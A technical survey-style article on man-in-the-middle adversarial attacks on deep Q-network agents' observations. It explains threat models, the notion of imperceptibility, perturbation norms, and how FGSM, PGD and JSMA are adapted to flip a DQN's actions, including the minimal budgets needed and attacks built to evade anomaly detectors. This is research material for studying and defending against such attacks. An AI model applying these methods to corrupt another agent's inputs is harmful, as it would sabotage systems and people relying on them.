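# Man-in-the-Middle Attacks on the Observations of Deep Q-Network Agents, and the Requirement That They Be Imperceptible

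## The deep Q-network and the adversary between it and its environment

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that plays a game, or controls some other system, by estimating how much future reward each available action will bring and taking the action with the highest estimate. It bases those estimates on observations of its environment, such as the frames of a video game. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an adversary between the environment and the agent intercepts each observation, alters it slightly and passes it on, so that the agent, usually called the victim, picks bad actions or learns a bad policy. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2017, mostly on Atari games. They generally require the alteration to be imperceptible and enforce this by capping its size, although the two requirements may not be equivalent.

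### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. In Pong, the state is the position and motion of the ball and the two paddles, the actions are up, down and standing still, and the reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. The agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

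$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately.

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. Q-values obey a recursion:

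$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. An agent with good Q-values takes the action with the highest one. In an invented example, a Pong agent estimates 1.31 for up, 1.28 for down and 0.90 for standing still, so it moves up. The action gap between up and down is only 0.03. An adversary can therefore send the paddle the wrong way without making the network badly wrong about the game, because shifting the difference between those two estimates by just over 0.03 is enough.

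A table of Q-values is impractical when the state is an image, because there are far too many possible images. The DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network with weights $\theta$. Its input is a stack of four consecutive greyscale frames, since a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Convolutional layers extract features from the stack by detecting local patterns, and further layers turn these features into one Q-value per action.

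Training needs a target, and the recursion supplies one. For an observed step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the training procedure nudges the weights so as to reduce

$$\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2$$

Two devices stabilise training. Successive frames of a game are very similar, which hinders learning, so the agent stores its steps in a replay memory and learns from random batches of them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched this memory off. The second device is the target network $\hat Q$, a copy of the main network whose weights $\theta^-$ stay fixed between synchronisations, so that the target does not shift with every update. Observations enter the formula twice, as $s$ and as $s'$, so an adversary present during training can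 corrupt both the input and the target.

### One time step with the adversary in place

With an adversary on the route, a step goes like this. The environment produces the true state $s_t$. The adversary computes a perturbation $\delta_t$ and hands over $s_t+\delta_t$. The network calculates its Q-values from the altered input, and the agent takes whichever action now looks best. The environment then moves on from the true state:

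$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q(s_t+\delta_t,a;\theta),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $P$ stands for the environment's own rules. The adversary changes only the picture the victim sees, so it can affect the environment only through the victim's actions. In Pong, altering a frame does not move the ball. If the attack works, the paddle goes down when it should have gone up, and the next true frame shows the paddle in a worse place.

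Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized this arrangement as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The standard model of imperfect observation did not fit because it gives each error a fixed probability, whereas an adversary picks the worst error available. They also built a toy environment with three states, in which the best ordinary policy gets no reward when an adversary shows it the wrong state every time, while a policy that acts at random still gets some because it ignores its observations.

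The same paper contains an upper limit on the damage. Write $B(s)$ for the set of observations that the adversary may substitute for $s$. Under the strongest adversary, the value a policy loses in any state is at most

$$\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how differently the policy spreads its probability over actions in the two cases. For a DQN this is less help than it looks. An agent that always takes the top action puts all its probability there, so the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ comes to about 19,800, and yet no policy could lose more than 200 in value to begin with (the best conceivable return is 100 and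 the worst −100). So the theorem guarantees zero damage when no allowed perturbation changes the action in any state, and otherwise it guarantees nothing. How much harm a bounded change does to a DQN is mostly something people have had to find out by experiment.

### What the adversary can reach, and when

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) set the basic rules of the attack. The adversary can change the pixel values of the game's frames but not the score, and it has no direct influence on the network's architecture, its weights, the reward function or the way the network learns. Later that year, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) kept these rules, put the exploration rate beyond the adversary's reach as well, and called the adversary a man in the middle. These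 restrictions have hardly changed since. In *WMAttack* (2026), which concerns agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, the attacker also cannot modify the environment's dynamics, the reward function, any weights or the training data.

The term "man in the middle" leaves open what the attacker can alter. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the man in the middle may also add noise to the reward, which makes it much stronger against an agent that is still learning. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists five targets for attacks on these systems: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The seven cases below concern only observations.

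An adversary also has to alter the observation before the agent acts on it. Behzadan and Munir allow it to do this by predicting the next state and preparing the perturbation in advance, by acting faster than the agent samples its observations, or by holding back each new observation until the altered one is ready. They assume, without showing, that one of these is available. The assumption causes no difficulty in a simulated game, which the experimenter can pause, but it is a real restriction on a live system. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, objected that attacks which solve an optimisation problem at each step can take longer than the interval between two observations. Getting onto the connection that carries the observations is at least possible, since the tool in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle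 IP Network* (2024) briefly halts a car camera's transmission and sends a fake frame in its place.

Behzadan and Munir suggest that an adversary in the physical world could also rearrange objects or light up certain areas with a laser pointer. This fits the definition rather badly, because moving an object changes the true state, and the environment will evolve from the new arrangement.

### The raw feed and the preprocessed input

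The formula $s_t+\delta_t$ does not specify where the adversary adds the perturbation $\delta_t$. Before the game's frames reach a DQN, software converts them to greyscale, shrinks them and stacks the last four, and the network takes this stack as its state. In Behzadan and Munir's Pong experiment, each processed frame is 80 by 80 pixels, so the network's input is 25,600 numbers.

An adversary who alters the finished stack can change all 25,600 values at every step, but one who intercepts the raw feed can change only the newest frame. The three older frames are already in the agent's memory and stay as the adversary left them until they drop out of the stack. Tekgul and colleagues object that earlier attacks compute a perturbation for the whole stack and so would have to edit frames that the agent has already stored. They give their own adversary read-only access to memory, arguing that one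 with write access could wreck the agent's performance directly and would have no use for subtle perturbations.

Preprocessing also affects the size of the change. Shrinking an image typically blends neighbouring pixels, which can wash out a fine pattern. A raw 8-bit image holds only whole grey levels from 0 to 255, so any change of less than half a level disappears in rounding. An experimenter who writes straight into the network's input, however, can add a thousandth of a level. A budget therefore means little unless the paper states the scale: 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, but too small to see or record if they run from 0 to 255. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) specifies that its bound applies to raw coordinates, before the victim normalises them, so a given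 number means different things in different environments.

### Adversarial examples

This matters because small changes to an image often have large effects on a network's output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that, for an image $C$ that a network classifies correctly, one can find a small $\delta$ such that the network misclassifies $C+\delta$, although a person can hardly tell the two images apart. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Random noise fools networks far less often, even when its magnitude is much larger. Szegedy's search method was slow, and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues soon replaced it with a faster one based on gradients, as *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) recounts.

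Behzadan and Munir reasoned that a Q-network should have the same weakness, because estimating Q-values and classifying images both involve fitting a function with a neural network. The analogy is good enough to build attacks on, but a Q-network's output can't be checked against a known label as a classifier's can. The attacker instead compares the network's action with the one it would have chosen on the clean input, and counts any difference as a success. Some of these changes do the agent no harm. If the ball is at the far side of the screen, it hardly matters where the paddle goes for the next few frames. A high rate of changed actions is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a fall in the score.

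### Four things "imperceptible" could mean

The requirement that the attack escape notice was there from the start. Behzadan and Munir cap the magnitude of the perturbation at a budget $\epsilon$ but don't limit which pixels the adversary may change. The cap is meant to "avoid detection and minimize influence on the environment's dynamics". The second reason makes sense if the adversary changes the environment itself, for example by shining a laser pointer or moving an object. It doesn't apply to a true man in the middle, because the altered frame never touches the environment. The only reason left is to avoid detection, and Behzadan and Munir don't say who would detect the attack.

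The obvious candidate for the observer who must not notice the perturbation is a person looking at the picture, and most of the vocabulary suggests this. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, describes the attack as the addition of an "imperceptible perturbation", and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) introduces adversarial images as "essentially indistinguishable to humans". But whether a person notices something depends on who is looking and how. Comparing two stills side by side is different from watching a game at full speed, and in many deployments nobody would be watching the agent's input at all. Behzadan and Munir tested their first attack on networks and did not show the frames to any viewers.

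Software is a more plausible guard. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) proposed a detector for altered observations, assuming that the adversary did not know about it. Tekgul and colleagues want their perturbations to evade both anomaly detectors and human observers, and they rely on a small norm for both. But in the same paper they present a detector that by their account catches every known perturbation against such agents, including their own, so the small norm did not hide their perturbations from software. Some later attacks treat size and stealth separately. *CIVA* (2026) describes an attack called Illusory, which stays within a budget and is also penalized for straying from a prediction of the clean frame, a penalty that would be redundant if the budget guaranteed stealth.

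In practice, most experiments limit a perturbation's norm, which is a measure of its overall size. The choice of norm matters a great deal. Suppose the 25,600 inputs of the Pong network are scaled from 0 to 1. One perturbation changes every input by 0.01, and another changes a single input from 0 to 1, turning a black pixel white. The first is larger in the Euclidean norm (1.6 against 1), but the second is 100 times larger in the maximum norm, which measures the largest change to any one input.

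| Measure | Every input changed by 0.01 | One pixel from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (largest single change) | 0.01 | 1 |
| L2 (Euclidean length) | 1.6 | 1 |
| L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 256 | 1 |

The faint haze is a hundred times smaller than the white dot by the first measure, but 256 times larger by the third. We cannot tell from any norm which of them a person would spot first.

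The fourth meaning is that the altered observation still shows the same situation. Zhang and colleagues come close to it when they ask that the permitted observations be "neighboring" states, so that what the agent receives remains meaningful, if inaccurate. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) gives the example of noise on the camera image of an object that a robot is handling. The image is inaccurate, but it still shows the object in the same place. By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' own example, a car plans its route from GPS coordinates. The observation there is the location itself, so any change, however small, gives a different place. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) makes roughly this distinction, between superficial alterations and those that change the ground-truth information the agent receives.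 The distinction is harder to see with images. Moving the ball in Pong a few pixels to the left alters only a handful of numbers but shows a different situation, which may call for a different action, while brightening the whole screen alters thousands of numbers and still shows the same situation.

The budget is therefore a proxy for three things it does not measure. It is reasonable to use one when studying how fragile a network is, since a fixed number lets researchers compare attacks, but it is poor evidence of whether anyone would notice an attack.

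### What the adversary knows, and when it attacks

A white-box adversary can read the victim's weights, so it can backpropagate through the network to calculate how each pixel influences each Q-value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) both use this information. Behzadan and Munir give the adversary this access in their second paper to study the worst case. The weights keep changing during training, so the adversary has to read them again at every step. An intruder with that much access to a real system could probably sabotage it in simpler ways.

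"Black-box" describes any adversary with less knowledge than this, and how much less varies between papers. In Behzadan and Munir's first paper, the adversary does not know the architecture or the weights, but it knows the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the target network updates. The black-box adversary in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* has access to the training environment but may not know which learning algorithm the victim used. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), it can query the policy and read its outputs. The adversary in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* has the least information, since it works from recordings of the task being done safely, which need not be recordings of the victim.

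Many black-box attacks rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one network to mislead others trained for the same task. The adversary can therefore train a replica, attack it with white-box methods, and feed the result to the victim. It is a little surprising that this works on DQNs, because random starting weights, exploration and batches give two Q-networks different weights even when they learn from the same recorded games.

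The timing of the attack changes what kind of harm is possible. In a test-time attack the agent has finished learning and its weights no longer change. Each altered observation can spoil an action, and the consequences can pile up over a game, but the network is as good as ever once the adversary leaves. In a training-time attack the altered observations go into the replay memory, and the network learns from them:

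$$\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s'+\delta',a';\theta^-)-Q(s+\delta,a;\theta)\big)^2$$

The reward $r$ in this expression is still the true one, although it is paired with a false observation, so the agent has some chance of learning to cope. But if the adversary keeps choosing $\delta'$ so that the target network prefers a particular bad action, training builds the resulting errors into the weights, where they remain after the attack ends. According to *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019), Behzadan and Munir were the first to investigate attacks on reinforcement learners during training, steering a DQN that was learning Pong towards a losing policy.

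## How gradient-sign and saliency-map methods choose and limit a perturbation

An adversary with white-box access to a DQN must still choose which pixels to change, in which direction and by how much. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes nearly all pixels very slightly, while the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few by a lot. Both methods use the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, which also give a rough estimate of how large a perturbation is needed to change the agent's action.

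### The linear case

Take a function that is just a weighted sum of its inputs, $g(x)=w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $w^\top\delta$, the sum of the products $w_i\delta_i$. If no input may move by more than $\epsilon$, each product can be at most $\epsilon|w_i|$, and it gets there when $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. So the best perturbation is

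$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad w^\top\delta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\|w\|_1$$

The gradient-sign method moves an input with a tiny weight as far as one with a large weight. Once one pixel has moved by $\epsilon$, moving the others by up to $\epsilon$ does not increase the perturbation's L-infinity norm.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples exist because many small input changes can add up to a large change in a model's output. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\epsilon mn$. This grows with $n$ even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Changes with random signs mostly cancel. The DQNs in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* take four frames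 of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. In a linear model with that many inputs and weights of equal magnitude, matching the signs of the weights would typically move the output 168 times as far as choosing signs at random.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected the rate at which the effect of a well-aimed perturbation grows with input size $n$, from $n$ to $\sqrt n$. The rate is lower because designers usually initialise a network with weights that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. They proved this for untrained networks of most common designs. In their experiments with image classifiers, the dependence on input size persisted after training and faded only under strong regularisation of the gradients.

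Goodfellow and colleagues tried the formula on logistic regression, where it is exact. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of $\epsilon=0.25$ raised the error rate of a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see. They defend it by arguing that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. But the same paper begins with a much stricter limit, since it says a classifier has no reason to respond to changes smaller than the precision of the sensor or file format. The L-infinity budget therefore already had two meanings in 2014, a change too small to record and a change that leaves the image readable.

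### From a weighted sum to a network

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but over a short enough distance its loss $J$ stays close to its tangent, $J(x+\delta)\approx J(x)+\nabla_xJ^\top\delta$. The gradient takes the place of $w$, and the result is FGSM:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights, whereas the adversary holds the weights fixed and uses it to adjust the image. This takes little compute because it needs only one backward pass.

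There is some dispute about how far the linear approximation can be trusted. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks are close to linear in practice. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear pieces of a network's function along different directions. It found significantly more along FGSM directions than along random ones, and concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the damage they predicted from the gradient alone matched the measured damage quite closely. Both findings can be right, since a function can bend many times along a line and still climb steadily, which is all FGSM needs. But any perturbation budget calculated from a gradient is an estimate and comes with no guarantee.

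### A greedy agent has no gradient

Since a game frame has no correct label to serve as $y$, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* uses the agent's own preferred action, assuming that the agent plays well. The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's probabilities and a distribution that assigns probability 1 to the preferred action. This loss works unchanged for agents that sample their actions from learned probabilities.

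FGSM fails when applied directly to a DQN's greedy policy. The policy gives the top action probability 1, so the loss is $-\log 1=0$. A tiny change to a pixel changes the Q-values but almost never changes which action has the highest one, so the loss stays at 0. Its gradient is therefore zero except at exact ties, and FGSM returns the frame unaltered.

The paper's repair is to pass the Q-values through a softmax, which turns any set of scores into probabilities:

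$$p_b=\frac{e^{Q(s,b)/T}}{\sum_c e^{Q(s,c)/T}},\qquad T=1$$

The adversary uses these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the agent goes on taking the top action as before. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats Q-values in the same way. If $a$ is the current top action, the loss is $-\log p_a$, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_sJ=\sum_{b\neq a}p_b\,\nabla_s\big(Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)\big)$$

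The attack pushes towards all the other actions at once, in proportion to their softmax probabilities. The invented Pong agent's estimates are 1.31 for up, 1.28 for down and 0.90 for standing still. The softmax gives down a weight of 0.37 and standing still 0.25, although down is only 0.03 below up and standing still is 0.41 below. Much of the push therefore goes towards standing still, which the attack probably can't make the agent choose. At a temperature $T$ of 0.01, practically all of it would go towards down. With only two actions, the temperature makes no difference, because there is only one other action to push towards and FGSM discards the gradient's length.

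Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* that an attack on an agent should aim for the worst action, because making the best action less probable does not necessarily make the worst one more probable. The worst action is the one with the lowest Q-value, and it has no counterpart among an image classifier's labels. Their adversary minimises $-\log p_w$, where $p_w$ is the probability of the worst action $w$. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same components in its test attack on a DQN.

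Pattanaik and colleagues prove that their loss is at its minimum when the worst action is most probable. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't imply that a single gradient step reaches that minimum. Raising the worst action's softmax probability also doesn't affect a DQN until that action overtakes every other. The worst action has the largest gap to close, so a small perturbation may be enough to make the agent choose a slightly worse action but not the worst one. "Worst" here means worst by the agent's own estimates, which Pattanaik and colleagues assume are close to the truth.

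### When one action overtakes another

The softmax is a convenience. To find out whether a given budget can change the action, it is simpler to compare two Q-values directly. Let $a$ be the current action, $b$ a rival, and

$$h_b=\nabla_s\big(Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)\big)$$

Close to $s$, the rival's lead over $a$ after a perturbation is

$$Q(s+\delta,b)-Q(s+\delta,a)\approx-\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\big)+h_b^\top\delta$$

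The term in brackets is the action gap. The rest is the linear case again with $h_b$ in place of $w$, so an adversary who may move each input by $\epsilon$ can add at most $\epsilon\|h_b\|_1$. To first order, then, $b$ overtakes $a$ when

$$\epsilon\,\|h_b\|_1>Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$$

The agent stops choosing $a$ as soon as another action has a higher Q-value, so the smallest budget that changes the action is roughly the smallest ratio of gap to gradient norm among the other actions. Forcing a particular action is harder when there are three or more actions, because the same perturbation has to make its Q-value the highest of all.

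It follows that a large action gap is not protection in itself. If someone multiplied every reward in the game by 100, the gaps in a perfectly rescaled network would be 100 times as large, but so would the gradients, and the adversary would need exactly the same budget. (The softmax attack at a fixed temperature of 1 would change under this rescaling, which is one more reason to see the temperature as a free choice.)

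The condition also uses the norm of a difference, so a pixel that raises every Q-value by the same amount adds nothing to it. Such a pixel changes the agent's estimate of how well the game is going but not its action. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. The gradients of different actions with respect to one feature were often similar, and the feature with the steepest gradient in the paper's example was the victim's health, which matters whatever the agent does next. A network's choice of action can therefore be fairly stable even when its Q-values are very unstable.

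The budget an attack needs can be smaller than one grey level. Suppose, for illustration, that the input has 28,224 values, the entries of $h_b$ have a mean absolute value of 0.002, and the gap is 0.05. Then $\|h_b\|_1$ is about 56.4, and the L-infinity attack succeeds once $\epsilon$ exceeds $0.05/56.4$, or about 0.00089, which is less than a quarter of one grey level. An adversary who can alter only the newest frame controls 7,056 values. If the gradient is spread evenly over the four frames, this adversary's threshold is four times as high, about 0.0035, which is still just under one grey level.

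These figures are only as accurate as the tangent approximation behind them. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) takes a more cautious approach, calculating lower and upper bounds on each Q-value over all perturbations within the budget. The adversary might induce an action if its upper bound exceeds the lower bounds of the others. If no action other than the agent's original choice $a$ meets this test, no perturbation within the budget can change that choice. If another action $b$ meets it, the change may still be impossible, because the perturbation that maximizes $b$'s Q-value need not be the one that minimizes $a$'s.

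### Three norms at the same epsilon

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* compares three versions of FGSM, each with a different norm. To make them comparable, the paper sets each budget to the size, in that version's norm, of a perturbation that changes every one of the $d$ inputs by exactly $\epsilon$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale their budgets the same way. In the table, $h$ is the gradient of the quantity the adversary wants to raise, which may be a loss or a difference between two Q-values. The budgets are for $\epsilon=0.001$ and $d=28{,}224$.

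| Norm | Budget | Best perturbation | First-order effect, ignoring the pixel range |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.001 | $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(h)$ | $\epsilon\lVert h\rVert_1$ |
| L2 | 0.168 | $\epsilon\sqrt d\;h/\lVert h\rVert_2$ | $\epsilon\sqrt d\,\lVert h\rVert_2$ |
| L1 | 28.2 | everything on the steepest inputs | $\epsilon d\,\lVert h\rVert_\infty$ |

The L2 version moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, and the L1 version spends the whole budget where the gradient is steepest. For any gradient,

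$$\|h\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\|h\|_2\le d\,\|h\|_\infty$$

so at equal $\epsilon$ the L1 version has the largest effect and the L-infinity version the smallest. The three are equal only if every entry of $h$ has the same magnitude. The more the network relies on a few pixels, the further they diverge.

The ordering doesn't really depend on the tangent, because any perturbation that changes each input by at most $\epsilon$ also fits within the L2 budget, and any perturbation within the L2 budget fits within the L1 budget. The L1 adversary can therefore choose from every perturbation available to the others, and more. The paper's finding that L1 attacks reduced Atari scores the most for a given $\epsilon$ is thus at least partly a result of how it set the budgets.

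Perturbations with the same $\epsilon$ can also differ in visibility across norms. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this scaling keeps the average signal-to-noise ratio the same across norms, and suggest that it could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception, but they describe finding a norm that matches perception as a project in its own right. At $\epsilon=0.001$, however, the L-infinity version changes every input value by a quarter of a grey level, while the L1 version can turn 28 values from black to white.

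### The pixel range and rounding

The formulas in the table leave out the limits on pixel values: a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white. Without those limits, the best L1 perturbation would put all 28.2 units on a single pixel. With them, the adversary starts with the steepest pixel and works down, pushing each one to the end of its range until the budget runs out. Turning a black pixel white uses one unit, and turning a mid-grey pixel black or white uses half a unit, so the budget covers about 28 black pixels or 56 mid-grey ones.

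In the illustrative example, suppose that the 28 steepest entries of $h_b$ are 0.02 each, ten times the average, and that all of those pixels can change by the full range. The L1 attack then shifts the comparison between the two actions by 0.56, against 0.056 for the L-infinity attack at the same $\epsilon$. Turning three pixels white would be enough to close the gap of 0.05. The tangent is much less accurate here, though, because each of these pixels changes by its whole range instead of a thousandth of it.

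Clipping weakens the L-infinity attack too. On an entirely black frame, every pixel that FGSM would darken stays black. If the gradient were equally steep at every pixel and its signs were evenly split, clipping would remove half the effect and double the threshold in the example to about 0.0018. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely available set of attack programs, describes clipping as an option for FGSM. Two experiments with the same nominal $\epsilon$ may therefore differ in whether their altered frames are valid images.

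Rounding to 8 bits would remove the perturbation of 0.00089, but an adversary on the raw feed can respond with an almost equally faint one by changing each pixel by one grey level, about 0.0039. This shifts the comparison by 0.22 over the full stack, more than four times the gap, and by 0.055 over the newest frame alone, which is just enough to exceed it. These figures ignore the greyscale conversion and shrinking that come before the network.

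### Repeated small steps

FGSM reads the gradient once, at the clean image, and then moves the full distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the result back within the budget. For the L-infinity norm, it sets any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Against a DQN, the adversary can use the same softmax loss as for FGSM or the difference between two Q-values.

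Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack. If PGD fails on a given frame, that is evidence of robustness but not proof, since Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist.

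Twenty steps of PGD take twenty backward passes for every frame, and that time matters to an adversary who has to finish before the agent acts. PGD also does not change what the budget means. Mądry and colleagues chose the L-infinity norm as a natural notion of similarity and left more comprehensive notions to future research.

### Saliency maps and the pixels they select

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed JSMA to change as few inputs as possible. In this targeted attack, the adversary decides in advance which output $t$ should be largest. The attack first computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives $\partial F_j/\partial x_i$ showing how each output $F_j$ responds to each input $x_i$. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries.

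From this table the adversary calculates a score for every pixel, and the scores together form the saliency map. Write $u_i$ for the derivative of the target output and $v_i$ for the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs:

$$S_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } u_i<0 \text{ or } v_i>0\\ u_i\,|v_i| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it raises the target output and lowers the sum of the other outputs. To choose pixels to darken, Papernot and colleagues reverse both conditions.

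The rest of the method is a greedy loop that never undoes an earlier choice. The adversary changes the highest-scoring pixel by a fixed amount $\theta$ (here a step size, not the network's weights), recalculates the Jacobian for the altered image, and picks the next pixel. It stops when the network outputs $t$ or when it reaches $\Upsilon$, the limit on the share of pixels changed.

Papernot and colleagues had to select pixels in pairs because very few single pixels met both conditions. In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum for the other classes of 0.1, so it just fails the second condition. Another has −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Added together, the pair has 4.5 and −5.9, which meets both conditions. Searching for pairs takes a lot of computation for a DQN, because its 28,224 inputs form about 398 million pairs and an exhaustive search would have to score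 all of them at every iteration.

The main experiment set $\theta$ to +1, which turns a pixel fully white in one step, and $\Upsilon$ to 14.5%, or at most 112 of the 784 pixels. Over 270,000 attempts, the attack reached its target 97.1% of the time, and the successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. Smaller steps required changing more pixels. Darkening pixels worked only 64.7% of the time, although the changes seemed harder to see.

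JSMA limits the number of changed pixels and, through $\theta$, the size of each change. With $\theta$ at +1, a changed pixel may go from black to white, the largest change possible under the L-infinity norm. Such a sparse perturbation is obvious on a plain background.

Papernot and colleagues tested their images on people, which is rare in this literature. They recruited 349 participants online and asked them whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. People correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those above that threshold. Papernot and colleagues conclude that humans cannot perceive the perturbation, but the study shows only that the digits stayed recognisable. Nobody asked the participants whether the images looked tampered with, and someone can read a 7 correctly while noticing thirty white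 specks around it. Software could detect the changes, because the squared differences between neighbouring pixels always added up to more in the altered images, although Papernot and colleagues warn that this check may not work in other settings.

### Saliency scores for Q-values

To use JSMA on a DQN, the adversary replaces the class outputs with Q-values and the target class with an action. This doesn't require a softmax. Papernot and colleagues avoided the softmax in their own network because it produced extreme derivatives, and used the ten scores from the layer before it. Probabilities must sum to 1, so when one rises the others fall by the same total, and $v_i$ is always $-u_i$. Scores and Q-values can all rise together, so meeting one of the two sign conditions doesn't guarantee meeting the other.

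This makes the saliency score a rather awkward fit for a DQN. The agent's action depends on the gap between the target's Q-value and the highest one, but $v_i$ sums over all the non-target actions. Suppose an agent has three actions, and brightening a pixel raises the target's Q-value by 0.10 and each of the others by 0.02. This narrows the gap by 0.08, yet the pixel scores zero. Brightening another pixel might raise the target by 0.01 and the current top action by 0.05 while lowering the third by 0.10. That pixel passes both conditions, yet brightening it widens the gap by 0.04. JSMA can still work, and Behzadan and Munir report that its success rate was 100% throughout their Pong experiment.

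### A dynamic step size in StarCraft

Lin and colleagues encountered the problem of Q-values rising together when they attacked a team of five StarCraft II units. The units used QMIX, which gives each agent its own recurrent DQN and combines the agents' Q-values with another network during training. The adversary could alter only one unit's observations, each a list of 96 features with values between −1 and 1.

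The attack has two stages. The adversary first trains its own DQN to find the actions by the victim that would hurt the victim's team the most. It then perturbs the victim's observation to induce those actions, using a modified JSMA that can raise or lower features. The method scores pairs of features and keeps a pair if changing both moves the target action's Q-value one way and the sum of the other actions' Q-values the opposite way. The "dynamic budget" in its name refers to the step size $\theta$. The attack starts with small steps and, if it fails, tries again with larger ones, up to a maximum.

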